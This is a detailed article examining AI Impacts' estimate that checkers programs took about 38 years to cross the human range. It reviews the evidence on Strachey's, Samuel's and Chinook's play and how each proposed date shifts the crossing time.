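# How long AI took to cross the human range in checkers: the AI Impacts case study

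## What did AI Impacts measure, and why?

In October 2020 the research group AI Impacts published *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, which estimates how long checkers programs took to improve from the level of a human novice to beyond that of the best human player. English draughts is another name for checkers. The estimate was about 38 years, and at least 33. Katja Grace, who ran the group, was the study's primary author.

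The *human range* on a task runs from the performance of a human beginner to that of the best human. The *crossing time* is the number of calendar years between the first program at beginner level (about as good as a human novice) and the first at superhuman level (better than the best human).

AI Impacts wants to know what advanced AI will do to the world. Katja Grace explained its approach to Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast interview, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. Questions like "will there be an intelligence explosion?" are too hard to answer directly, so the group keeps splitting them into smaller questions until it reaches one that a person can look up. One such question was whether decent cotton gins existed before Eli Whitney's. The checkers study addresses another, with a small table at the top of a web page and the supporting evidence underneath.

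### The human range argument

AI Impacts wanted to check a claim that goes back to a drawing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky often drew it in lectures and described it in a 2008 essay, Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*. Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Albert Einstein, because they deal only with human minds. Yudkowsky's own line has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein crowded near the left end, with the two humans almost touching. The line then continues far to the right, beyond any human.

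Yudkowsky placed Einstein and the village idiot close together because their brains have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He described any genetic differences between them as "engine tweaks". The village idiot's brain differs far more in design from a chimpanzee's than from Einstein's. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the writer Douglas Hofstadter objected to the diagram, telling Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

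Yudkowsky's chart puts Einstein and the village idiot close together in brain design, but it doesn't show how long AI would take to get from one level to the other. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* separates performance, meaning how well a mind does at tasks, from development effort, meaning how hard it is to build a machine that does as well. A forecast that AI will cross the human range quickly has to assume that the two are also close in development effort.

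*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) sets out the *human range argument* in order to reject it. The argument is that the brains of the slowest and the sharpest humans are almost identical, so the human range must be very narrow among all possible minds. An AI that has reached the bottom of the range would then need only a little more work to reach the top, and would cross it "in a blink" instead of spending years as an employable but limited worker. Grace's objection is that a genius may be a better copy of the common human design rather than a better design.

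The argument had a large audience. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quoted a TED talk from that year in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used much the same chart. Bostrom said AI would reach the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and the village idiot after more again, but would pass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later". He compared AI to a train that does not stop at "Humanville Station".

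Scott Alexander put dates on the idea in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). On the everyday picture, AI might reach mouse level in 2020, chimpanzee level in 2030, the level of an average person in 2040 and Einstein's level in 2050. People would then have ten years to get used to mediocre machines before a brilliant one arrived. If Yudkowsky is right, the first two dates could stay the same, but AI could reach the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. Alexander thought this would be disorienting, and dangerous if the AI's goals did not match what people want.

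People who work on AI risk argue about *takeoff speed*, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because it affects how much time people would have to respond. One day would be too short to notice a problem, let alone write a law about it. Grace told Filan that if a fast intelligence explosion is likely, people may need to prepare beforehand for whatever they want to happen after it.

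### Testing the argument on past crossings

In 2015 nobody could test the argument on general AI, because none had crossed the human range. But programs had crossed it in particular skills, and the argument ought to apply to those too. A checkers novice and a champion also have nearly identical brains. If that similarity meant it took little development effort to get from one level to the other, a program that had caught up with the novice should have caught up with the champion soon afterwards.

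In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, Grace (2015) used the record of games as evidence, mainly chess, which took roughly four decades to cross the human range. Grace argued that if programs usually take a long time to cross the range in single skills, general AI will probably also take a while to get from the least demanding paid work to the work of an AI researcher. If general ability combines many narrow skills that each cross the range gradually and at different times, it probably won't jump much more sharply than those skills do.

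The crossing time is a crude measure of development effort. AI Impacts has no formal unit for effort, and a calendar year counts the same whether one enthusiast or a funded laboratory did the work. This matters in checkers because the first programmers worked on the game in their spare time. Still, calendar time is a suitable measure here because the human range argument is a prediction about how sudden the crossing will look to people watching it.

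AI Impacts first estimated how long checkers programs took to cross the human range in January 2015, as one of five examples in *The range of human intelligence*. It used two data points. Wikipedia's timeline of AI listed a 1952 program that could challenge a respectable amateur, and in 1994 the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player ever. AI Impacts concluded that checkers programs took around forty years to go from amateur to world-class play, but said it did not know whether progress in between was incremental. Two data points are not enough to distinguish steady progress from decades of neglect followed by rapid improvement.

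The 2020 study replaced this with a page on checkers alone. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists that page with others on chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

### The game, and how a program plays it

*Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) describes the version of checkers popular in North America and the British Commonwealth. The game uses 32 squares of an 8 × 8 board, and each side starts with 12 pieces. An ordinary piece moves one square diagonally forward. It captures by jumping over an enemy piece, and can capture several in one turn. A player who can capture must do so. A piece that reaches the far edge of the board becomes a king, which can also move backward. A player with no pieces or no legal moves loses.

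Arthur Samuel, who wrote one of the earliest checkers programs, described how a program chooses a move in the *IBM Journal* of July 1959. The program generates its own possible moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those replies. The unit for this look-ahead is the *ply*, one move by one player, so a move and the reply to it make two ply. Looking ahead to the end of the game is out of the question. Samuel put the number of choices in a complete search at perhaps 10⁴⁰, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. So the program stops after a few ply and applies an *evaluation function*, the formula by which a program scores a position it cannot play out to the end. Samuel's formula was a weighted sum:

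score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures a feature of the position, and each w sets how much that feature counts. The advantage in pieces mattered most, with a king counted as one and a half ordinary pieces.

The program chooses a move by working backward from the scored positions, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose move A allows two replies, which lead to positions scored +6 and −2, while the replies to move B lead to +1 and +2. Move A is then worth −2, because the opponent would avoid the +6 position, and move B is worth +1, so the program plays B. Samuel called this procedure "minimax". A program can improve by looking more ply ahead or by using a better evaluation function, but the number of positions grows quickly with each extra ply. With five legal moves in every position, a search of four ply ends in 625 positions and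 a search of eight ply in about 390,000.

### The table and its arithmetic

AI Impacts divides the history of checkers programs into three periods. The first runs from the first attempt, in 1951, to beginner level, which Grace dated to about 1956 and in any case before 1961. The table gives its length as about 4 years, and less than 10. The second period, the crossing of the human range, runs from beginner level to superhuman level in 1994 and took about 38 years, and more than 33. The third lasted 13 years, from 1994 to 2007.

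The last date, 2007, is when Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that they had *weakly solved* the game. A game is weakly solved when we know the result of perfect play from the starting position and a method for securing that result. For checkers the result is a draw, and their program can get at least a draw against any opponent, with either colour. Grace took this as the end of progress but marked the date with an asterisk, because a program could still get better at beating players who make mistakes. The proof does not necessarily contain the winning line after an opponent's blunder. This does not affect the crossing time, which ends in 1994.

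The table's figures of 38 years for 1956 to 1994 and 33 years for 1961 to 1994 match the dates. For the first period, 1951 to 1956, the table has "~4" years, but the difference is 5. The figure may have been rounded down, because the study's notes say the first program ran on 30 July 1951 and the television demonstration behind the 1956 date took place on 24 February 1956, about four years and seven months later.

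A second, slightly more important inconsistency is in the date for beginner level. The table puts beginner level before 1961, but the text beneath it says that programs were definitely past that level "by 1962", based on a game played that year. If 1962 is the right limit, the minimum crossing time drops from 33 years to 32.

The minimum of 33 years assumes the latest possible start. Grace knew that a program had reached beginner level by 1961, but not exactly when. Since the end is fixed at 1994, an earlier start would make the crossing longer. A start in 1958, for example, would give 36 years.

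The figure of 38 years is a best guess, not a maximum, so quoting the study's result as "33 to 38 years" is slightly misleading. A program could have reached beginner level before 1956. The earliest possible date is 1951, when the first program ran, which would make the crossing 43 years long. The study's own dates therefore give a range of 33 to 43 years.

AI may have reached beginner level earlier than the 2020 study says. In 2015, AI Impacts accepted that a program from 1952 could challenge a respectable amateur. Such a program would already have been past beginner level, but the 2020 study dates beginner level to 1956. Grace did not comment on the change, but wrote that the timing and quality of Samuel's early programs were ambiguous. If the crossing started in 1952, it took 42 years.

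The human range argument predicts that getting a machine to the bottom of the human range takes longer than crossing the range. In checkers the reverse happened. Reaching the bottom took about 5 years, and crossing the range took about 38. Even if the machine reached the bottom in 1961, the date most favourable to the argument, the figures are 10 and 33 years. This comparison deserves limited weight, because it counts from the first checkers program and so leaves out the work of building a computer to run it.

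### Wins against people, and data from Wikipedia

To compare checkers programs with humans, AI Impacts looked at the programs' direct success against human players. For chess, it instead used Elo ratings, which put humans and programs on a common scale where a beginner has about 800 points and a world champion about 2,800.

This choice makes the result easy to understand, but it also makes it depend on a handful of games. Each game shows only that a certain program beat or drew with a certain person on a certain day, so judging the program's strength depends on what is known about that person. The games don't show how strong programs were in, say, 1975, as a series of ratings would. The firm limit on the start of the crossing rests on one game that Samuel's program won against a player of disputed strength. The end rests on Chinook's six draws with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Grace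 concluded from these only that the program was "close to as good as the best player", but the table counts this rough equality as superhuman. The 2020 study adds nothing to the 2015 page about the decades in between.

Most of the data came from Wikipedia, whose accounts of these events contradicted one another in several places, and Grace advised readers to treat what was left as "somewhat unreliable". The study does not list the contradictions. AI Impacts last updated the page in March 2021 but did not change the table.

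The warning applies less to the two late dates, which are easy to confirm from the people who did the work. Schaeffer and Lake report the six drawn games of 1994, and the 2007 paper is the announcement of the solution. The date of beginner level is much less certain. Grace's evidence for 1956 was the television demonstration and a story that showing the program to IBM's shareholders raised the company's share price by fifteen points. Grace wrote that this "weakly suggests" play of at least beginner level.

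## When did a checkers program first play as well as a beginner?

Christopher Strachey, a schoolteacher in England, and Arthur Samuel, at IBM, wrote the programs that matter for dating the first beginner-level play. Strachey's program was playing by 1952, but there is little evidence of how well. Samuel's program is much better documented, and the evidence supports AI Impacts' date of 1956 more strongly than the share-price story does.

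### Strachey's program

Strachey, a mathematics teacher at Harrow School, started on a checkers program in 1950. AI Impacts counts a July 1951 run as the first attempt. It took place on the Pilot ACE, an experimental computer at the National Physical Laboratory near London, and did not produce a game. According to History of Information's *"Game of Draughts," One of the Earliest Computer Games*, the program used up all of the machine's memory. *A Checkered Past* (2019), an Oxford master's thesis that draws on Strachey's papers, dates the memory failure to May and attributes the July failure to programming errors.

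Strachey then rewrote the program for the Ferranti Mark I, a computer in Manchester with more memory. David Link, who worked on reviving the program on an emulator, described it in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2012). The dates on Strachey's papers show that he did most of the work in June and July 1952, and the papers include printouts of games he played against the machine. So a computer probably first played checkers in 1952.

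Strachey's evaluation function counted only pieces, with three points for a king and one for an ordinary piece. The program usually looked three ply ahead because a deeper search took too long. *A Checkered Past* calculates that, with ten legal moves in each position and ten moves examined per second, three ply took 100 seconds and a fourth would have taken about 17 minutes.

The short search caused the program to give away its pieces one after another when the opponent was about to get a king, probably because captures are compulsory. Giving up a piece lowered the program's score by one point but forced the opponent to use a move taking it. This pushed the new king, which would have lowered the score by two points, beyond the third ply, where the search ended. Strachey's remedy was to make the program search further whenever one of the last two moves was a capture.

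Strachey wrote that the program could play a complete game at a reasonable speed. Link disagrees, because the program had no code for handling the end of a game or detecting that it was over. Strachey's notes describe a "tolerable game" up to that stage. Link does not report who won the games on the printouts. We can only guess from the program's design, but it may have reached beginner level in 1952. Its three-ply search was enough to see a simple exchange of pieces coming, which people who have just learned the rules often miss.

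### How Samuel's program learned

Samuel became interested in checkers in 1947 at the University of Illinois. He hoped a showy program would attract money for a computer project that was running out of funds. He had a first version running on an IBM 701 in 1952, moved it to the IBM 704 in 1954, and finished a version that learned from experience in 1955. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes two learning methods, which he tested separately.

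In *rote learning*, the program stored positions from its games along with the scores that its search had given them. Suppose it always searches three ply. Each stored score then reflects the three ply after that position. If the same position turns up at the end of a later search, the program can use the stored score instead of its evaluation function, and so effectively looks six ply ahead while searching only three. It stores the new score too, which can later extend another search to nine ply.

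Samuel had to solve two practical problems. The first was that the program could reach a won position and then take too long to win, because every move still led to a win eventually. He made it shrink a score slightly for each ply of delay, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one. The second problem was storage, so the program gave each position an age, which rose as play went on and halved whenever the program used the position, and deleted positions that grew too old.

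The program trained by playing against itself, following games from books and playing many people, including several checkers masters. It learned to play the opening very well and to recognise most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. It had stored about 53,000 positions, and Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many to play the middle game much better. He rated it a "better-than-average novice", but definitely not an expert.

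*Generalization learning* adjusted the weights in the evaluation function instead of storing positions. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during a game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too many games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero to get it out of a probable dead end.

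To find out which weights to change, Alpha compared the score its evaluation function had given the position at its previous move with the score it now got by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference *delta*:

delta = score from looking ahead now − score of the earlier position

If delta was positive, the earlier position was better than the evaluation function had suggested, so the features that had counted in its favour deserved more weight. For each feature the program kept a correlation C, between −1 and +1, and updated it as play went on. Samuel's rule amounts to a running average:

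new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

Here s is +1 if the feature had moved the earlier score in the same direction as delta, and −1 if in the opposite direction. N rose in steps from 16 to 256, so no single move could change C by much. The program gave the largest weight to the feature with the strongest correlation and scaled the other weights down from it in powers of two. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and replaced those whose correlations stayed weak.

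Samuel did not let the program change the weight for the advantage in pieces. Without that fixed weight, the program could have brought delta to zero by scoring positions by something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

The first test was a series of 28 games, and Samuel reported the quality of play as it went along:

| Games | Alpha's wins and losses | Quality of play |
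|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 wins, 4 losses | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 wins, 1 loss | Improving steadily, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 wins, 2 losses | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs who played it |
| 22–28 | 2 wins, 5 losses | Approaching "a better-than-average player" |

The wins and losses are against Beta, which used Alpha's earlier weights, so they don't measure strength against people. The verdicts in the last column are better evidence, although Samuel did not name the people who gave them. After 28 games, the program still had not learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a particular corner. In a second series, Samuel made the learning more cautious, and Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6.

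Samuel concluded that a program could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it. This did not require strong play, since in a 1967 sequel he described the programmer, meaning himself, as "not a very good checker player".

### The evidence for 1956

The share-price story is poor evidence for Grace's date, because a computer that played legal checkers, even badly, might have impressed IBM's shareholders in 1956.

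A footnote on the same page of the study offers better evidence. It quotes *One Jump Ahead*, the 1997 book by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook came decades later. Schaeffer wrote that Samuel soon had a program "capable of easily defeating novice players", and immediately afterwards described the television demonstration of February 1956. The passage is imprecise about dates, and Schaeffer was writing about events forty years earlier. Samuel himself rated the program more modestly in 1959, as slightly better than the average novice, which would not be enough to beat novices easily. But both descriptions put the program at beginner level or above.

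In the summer of 1956, Samuel spoke at the Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that founded artificial intelligence as a field. According to *A Checkered Past*, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff was amazed that the program could beat its programmer. Samuel may have been a weak player, but he had been thinking about checkers for nearly a decade, so a program that could beat him was probably at least as good as a beginner. Strachey saw the program in 1957 and wrote in a private notebook that it played "a very tolerable game".

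This record also makes it hard to believe the claim, which AI Impacts accepted in 2015, that a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952. Samuel's first version did not learn, and *A Checkered Past* reports that he needed two more years to get an "interesting game" out of it. The claim fits the later program, which amateurs called tricky but beatable.

### The game against Robert Nealey

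The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints Schaeffer's account of the 1962 game on which Grace based the firm limit. In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman were preparing *Computers and Thought*, the first collection of AI research, and asked Samuel for a paper with an appendix on his program's best game. Samuel wanted a strong opponent for the program and chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut.

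IBM's *Research News* called Nealey a former Connecticut champion and one of the best players in the country, but he did not win the state title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won it. He did not enter the US championship or the other top events, and his reputation seems to have come from beating local players.

Nealey noted that the first 15 moves followed published play, except where he deviated to try to confuse the machine. Chinook later found that the game was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last man off his back row. Players keep men there to stop the opponent from getting kings, so this let the program get a king unopposed. Chinook needed to search only eleven ply to find a forced win for the program, and it found only one other move that would have kept the draw.

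The program then made its own mistake on its 25th move, weakening its back row and giving Nealey a chance to get a king and draw. Samuel had annotated this move as a masterstroke. Nealey missed the chance and soon conceded. He wrote afterwards that the machine had played the ending perfectly, and that no human had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954.

Schaeffer had spent years working against the belief that Samuel had mastered checkers, so he had a reason to downplay the game. But he printed all the moves, so anyone can check them with a modern checkers program. The win shows that Samuel's program was well past beginner level by 1962, but it is very weak evidence of how close it was to master level.

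The rematch the following year is better evidence of the program's strength because it had six games instead of one. Nealey played from home and mailed his moves to IBM, and the match lasted more than five months. The program, now running on an IBM 7094, usually took about a minute per move and looked between six and twenty moves ahead. Nealey won one game and drew the other five. The program lost the match, but the draws show that it could compete with a good local player.

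### Games against champions

The 1967 version of Samuel's program used a shortcut that the computer scientist John McCarthy named *alpha-beta pruning*. Suppose the program has found that move B is worth +1. It then examines move A and finds a reply that would leave it at −2. It can drop move A without checking the other replies, because the opponent can already hold A to −2. Samuel calculated that with eight legal moves in each position, a search of ten ply would take more than 1,000 hours without pruning, and about five minutes if the program always examined the best moves first. In practice, the savings were smaller but still large.

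Even so, the best humans still played better than the program. Schaeffer wrote that in 1966 IBM sponsored the world championship match between Walter Hellman, the American champion, and Derek Oldbury of England, on condition that both play Samuel's program. Each played four games against it, and the program lost all eight. In a footnote to *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel wrote instead that Hellman played the program in 1965, won all four games by mail, and drew one hurried game across the board. The footnote does not mention Oldbury, but adds that K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, had recently beaten the program twice.

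These may be two separate events, or Schaeffer may have the date wrong and have left out the draw. Samuel's version of the games with Hellman is more trustworthy, since he was writing about his own program within two years of the games. The disagreement doesn't affect the crossing time, because in both accounts the program won no games against the world champion, and Samuel wrote that it could not outplay masters.

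### The belief that Samuel had solved checkers

The public remembered the win over Nealey but not the losses. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman predicted that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years. In 1979 *Omni* magazine wrote that computers had become unbeatable at the game several years earlier. According to the University of Alberta page, researchers considered checkers solved, moved on to chess, and largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years.

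The belief also cost Schaeffer a grant. He applied to Canada's main science funding agency for money to use checkers in AI research, and the agency refused. In 1992 he asked one of its members why, and the answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" So for much of the time that checkers programs took to cross the human range, hardly anyone was trying to improve them.

A group at Duke University was an exception. In January 1980 Martin Gardner reported in *Scientific American* that two of its members, Jensen and Truscott, ranked their program about tenth in the world. Their colleague Bierman thought it was already "knocking at the door" of the world championship. Schaeffer lists this among the "nonsense" that people wrote about checkers after Samuel, but cites no games to refute it. Without results against top players, the ranking is only the Duke group's opinion of its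 own program. If the ranking was right, a program came close to the top of the human range about 14 years before 1994.

### The defensible start dates

The Duke dispute concerns the upper part of the human range and leaves the start of the crossing alone. For the start, four dates have some support:

| Start | Evidence | Years to 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Strachey and Samuel both had programs running, with no recorded results against novices | 42 |
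| 1956 | Samuel's program could beat Samuel, and novices according to Schaeffer | 38 |
| 1959 | Samuel rated his program a better-than-average novice | 35 |
| 1962 | Samuel's program beat Nealey | 32 |

AI Impacts could have used 1959 instead of 1962 as its firm latest start date, because Samuel had reported in print by 1959 that his program played better than the average novice. That would have raised the minimum crossing time from 33 years to 35. A 1951 start is too early, because the program that ran that year could not play. The crossing therefore began between 1952 and 1959 and took 35 to 42 years, with 1956 still the best single guess for the start.

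## When did a program become better than the best human?

AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing to 1994, when Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley and became champion after he withdrew. By then Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, but nobody had shown that it was better. The evidence for superhuman play is stronger for 1996, a year after Tinsley died.

According to Smillie's *Review of One Jump Ahead*, Chinook began in 1988, when two colleagues asked Jonathan Schaeffer over lunch what had happened to computer checkers. He was then preparing a chess program for a championship. After it finished in the middle of the field in 1989, he began working seriously on checkers. Propp's *Chinook* (1997), an eyewitness account of the 1994 match, quotes Schaeffer as calling himself a "rank amateur" at checkers, and the best player on his team was only a moderate club player.

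### How Chinook worked

Like Samuel's program, Chinook searched ahead and used an evaluation function to score the positions where the search stopped. It also had a library of opening moves and a database of endgames, both prepared before play.

In 1992 Chinook searched at least 19 ply ahead on average, using alpha-beta pruning. The 1994 computer had twice as many processors, each five times as fast, which added at least two ply. Propp gives lower figures, 17 ply in 1992 and 19 in 1994, but the same gain. Chinook searched deeper than this minimum on promising lines and stopped early on weak ones.

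A search that stops at the wrong moment can miss a capture, as Strachey found in 1952. About half of Chinook's major scoring errors came from one trick, in which a player gives up a piece and then takes two with a double jump. The team worked out in advance whether the trick succeeds in each of 8 million simplified positions and stored the answers in a one-megabyte table. Whenever the table flagged a position, Chinook searched further before scoring it. The table and checks for a few other patterns removed about three quarters of the major errors.

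Like Samuel's, the evaluation function was a weighted sum, with about two dozen main features. An ordinary piece was worth 100 points. In *Man Versus Machine*, his account of the 1992 match, Schaeffer considered a lead of 50 points serious and one of 75 probably decisive. The team set the weights by hand because the automatic methods they tried, including neural networks, did not do as well. The program that caught up with the best human therefore did not use learning, which had been Samuel's main idea.

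The endgame databases held the exact result of every position with few enough pieces on the board. To build them, a program starts with one piece, where the side that owns it has won, and then adds pieces one at a time. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. The program applies these rules until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, which the program has already solved.

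In 1992 the databases covered all positions with up to seven pieces and some with eight, about 40 billion in total. By the 1994 match they covered 148 billion, including every position with four pieces against four. Schaeffer's slides for a 2007 talk, *One Jump Ahead*, give 406 billion for 1994, but that is the number of positions with exactly eight pieces, which the team did not finish until July 1995.

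When a search reached a stored position, Chinook could use the exact result instead of an estimate. In most games it could work out the final result, usually a draw, within the first ten moves. In one 1992 game it briefly reported a draw with all 24 pieces still on the board.

The opening library was Chinook's weakest part in 1992. Schaeffer then traded his six-piece databases for the openings that Martin Bryant had collected for a rival program, Colossus. This gave Chinook about twelve times as much opening knowledge. Chinook spent months checking these positions with searches of at least 19 ply and corrected several hundred of them. Because Tinsley had a phenomenal memory for published play, the team also looked for strong moves that were new or forgotten. In eight openings they found a move that would give Chinook a good chance of winning if Tinsley allowed it.

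### The matches with Tinsley

Two experts who start from the usual position nearly always draw. Tournaments therefore choose the first three moves at random from a list of 144 openings, and opponents play each opening twice, once from each side.

Even with this rule, Tinsley hardly ever lost. He had been world champion from 1955 to 1958 and again from 1975. *Checkers Is Solved* counts three losses between 1950 and 1991, while Propp counts nine in over a thousand tournament games up to 1994. These are Chinook's main results against Tinsley and the two players closest to him:

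| Date | Opponent and event | Chinook's wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | Tinsley, US championship | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| December 1990 | Tinsley, exhibition | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| August 1992 | Tinsley, title match | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| April 1994 | Derek Oldbury, test match | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| July 1994 | Don Lafferty, practice match | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| August 1994 | Tinsley, US championship | 0 | 0 | 4 |
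| August 1994 | Tinsley, title match | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| August 1994 | Lafferty, title match | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| January 1995 | Lafferty, title match | 1 | 0 | 31 |

Chinook came second to Tinsley in the 1990 US championship without losing a game, which earned it the right to challenge him for the world title. But Tinsley could still detect trouble earlier than Chinook could. After Chinook's tenth move in one game of the December exhibition, he said, "You'll regret that." Chinook's scores did not show that it was in trouble until move 35.

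The American and English checkers federations refused to let a computer play for a human title. Tinsley resigned the title so he could play Chinook anyway, and the federations then created a separate man-machine championship.

The score of the 1992 match makes Tinsley look slightly more dominant than he was. One of his four wins was a forfeit in game 18, when Chinook stopped responding in a drawn position. Another came in game 39, when Chinook had to win and Schaeffer had set it to take more risks. But Tinsley also overlooked a win in game 7. One of the 33 draws was never played, because the two sides agreed to draw two games after a display program crashed Chinook in the first of them. Schaeffer had no doubt that the better player had won.

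In April 1994 Chinook beat Oldbury, who held the human title that Tinsley had given up. In each of its three wins, Chinook had calculated that the game was a draw. It then chose the drawing moves that seemed hardest to answer, and Oldbury eventually made a mistake. At the US championship that August, Chinook shared first place with Tinsley and Lafferty. It was the first time in over 40 years that Tinsley had not won outright.

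The rematch in Boston was meant to last 30 games. Tinsley nearly lost the second but found the only move that saved him. After six draws he felt ill, and on 18 August he resigned the match and the title. Doctors diagnosed him with cancer within days.

Six draws are weak evidence that Chinook had caught up. In the 1992 match, 33 of 39 games ended in draws. If each game in Boston had the same chance of a draw, the probability of six in a row would be

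(33/39)⁶ ≈ 0.37

Even if Tinsley had been as far ahead as he was in 1992, the match would still have had more than a one-in-three chance of opening this way.

Chinook's results against everyone else are better evidence. It lost 7 of 99 tournament and match games in 1992, and one of 152 games against masters and grandmasters in 1994 and 1995. That one loss was to Lafferty. The team later traced it to a programming error, while Propp blames the slower backup computer Chinook was using. By Propp's count, Tinsley lost fewer than one tournament game in a hundred, which is about the same rate. But a second loss would have made Chinook's rate worse than his, so these figures support only the claim that the two were roughly equal.

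Chinook's programmers wrote in 1996 that the Boston match did not settle whether their program was better than Tinsley, and *Checkers Is Solved* repeats this. Schaeffer's slides include the opinion that Tinsley in his prime "would crush Chinook". The label "superhuman" in the AI Impacts table is therefore too strong for 1994.

AI Impacts made a plainer mistake on its 2015 page, where it wrote that in 1994 Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player ever. That player was presumably Lafferty, who stepped in after Tinsley withdrew, but their 1994 match was tied. Chinook first won a title match against him in January 1995, by a single game.

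### Better than every living player

Tinsley died in April 1995. By early 1996 the American Checker Federation rated Chinook at 2712 points and the next-highest player, Ron King, at 2632. Under the federation's system, a player rated 80 points above an opponent has a 60% chance of winning. Chinook had also played King 16 times, winning seven games and losing none.

The University of Alberta dates Chinook's clear superiority over every human to 1996, when the team retired it. The university's *Historical News* records that Chinook won the US national tournament in November 1996 with 30 of a possible 32 points. Chinook also played 20 games by mail against Jerry Childers, the world champion in that format, between May 1996 and July 1997, winning eight and drawing twelve.

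Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reported that Chinook "soundly beat the top human player in 1996". That probably refers to the national tournament. King had challenged Chinook for the man-machine title in 1995, but Propp says nobody funded the match. The project's news page lists only a two-game exhibition between King and Chinook, in July 1997.

So 1996 is a better date than 1994 for when a program surpassed the best living human. But this is partly because Tinsley, the best human player, had died, and King was much easier to surpass.

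### The 2007 proof

Schaeffer thought only solving the game could settle the question. A program that plays perfectly never loses, and even Tinsley occasionally made a losing mistake.

By 2005 the team had extended the endgame databases to every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. They then used a forward search to connect the start of the game to the databases. A managing program tracked which positions still needed a result and sent the most useful ones to about 50 computers. Each computer ran Chinook's usual search for about 15 seconds. If that failed to prove a result, it ran another method for 100 seconds, starting with the lines that looked easiest to prove. Compulsory captures clear the board quickly, so these lines soon reached positions with ten pieces, where the databases supplied the exact answer.

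The team could skip most positions. To prove that Black, who moves first, can at least draw, they needed to find only one Black move in each position that avoided a loss against every White reply. They did the same with the sides reversed to prove that White can at least draw. Black has seven possible first moves. After one of them, written 9–13, White's best reply leads to a draw. The team then proved that none of the other six wins for Black, so the game is a draw. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007) puts the number of positions they had to evaluate at 10¹⁴ out of 5 × 10²⁰, or one in five million.

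Because of the same shortcut, the solution doesn't guarantee the best play against a weak opponent. If White makes a poor move, the proof only has to show that Black still gets at least a draw. The team didn't need to find out whether Black could win, so the winning line may be missing. The proof also doesn't rank drawing moves, although Chinook beat Oldbury three times by choosing the ones that were hardest to answer.

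The proof is also less useful in tournaments, because it solves the game from the normal starting position. The team needed results for only 19 three-move openings to do this, while the tournament list has 144. Perfect play from the normal start does not show that a program would have beaten Tinsley in a match, so 2007 is not a better end date than 1996.

### The crossing time with other dates

AI Impacts' estimate of about 38 years runs from 1956 to 1994. Other defensible dates change it by several years:

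| Start | End in 1990: second to Tinsley | End in 1994: level with Tinsley | End in 1996: better than any living player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 34 years | 38 years | 40 years |
| 1959 | 31 years | 35 years | 37 years |
| 1962 | 28 years | 32 years | 34 years |

The 1990 column dates Chinook's superiority too early. Chinook lost to Tinsley that December and again in 1992, and it wasn't reliably ahead of other players either, since Lafferty beat it in tournament play in 1991 and 1993. The 1962 row starts too late, because Samuel had reported better-than-novice play by 1959. Without that column and row, the range is 35 to 40 years. With 1956 as the best guess for the start, a strict reading of "superhuman" gives 40 years, only two more than the study's figure. A start in 1952, which is possible but poorly supported, would add four years.

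### Years of work and years of neglect

The 38 years from 1956 to 1994 divide roughly like this:

| Period | Years | Work on checkers programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1967 | 11 | Samuel improves his program and publishes his second paper |
| 1967–1989 | 22 | Little work, apart from the Duke program in the 1970s |
| 1989–1994 | 5 | Schaeffer's team builds Chinook and wins the title |

That makes about 16 years of serious work and 22 years of neglect. Counting the Duke group's work would move a few years from neglect to serious work. The University of Alberta counts more than 25 years of neglect, but that must include years when Samuel was still improving his program.

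The amount of effort in each active year also differed. Samuel worked on checkers in his spare time. Sturtevant writes in *When will human intelligence be surpassed?* that Chinook took ten people and more than 200 computers.

Chinook finished second in the US championship about a year after the project began and won the title after five years. Its approach was "quite unlike" Samuel's, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, so it did not continue from where he had left off. A 1991 abstract by the Chinook team, on the University of Alberta site, attributes the program's early strength largely to brute force.

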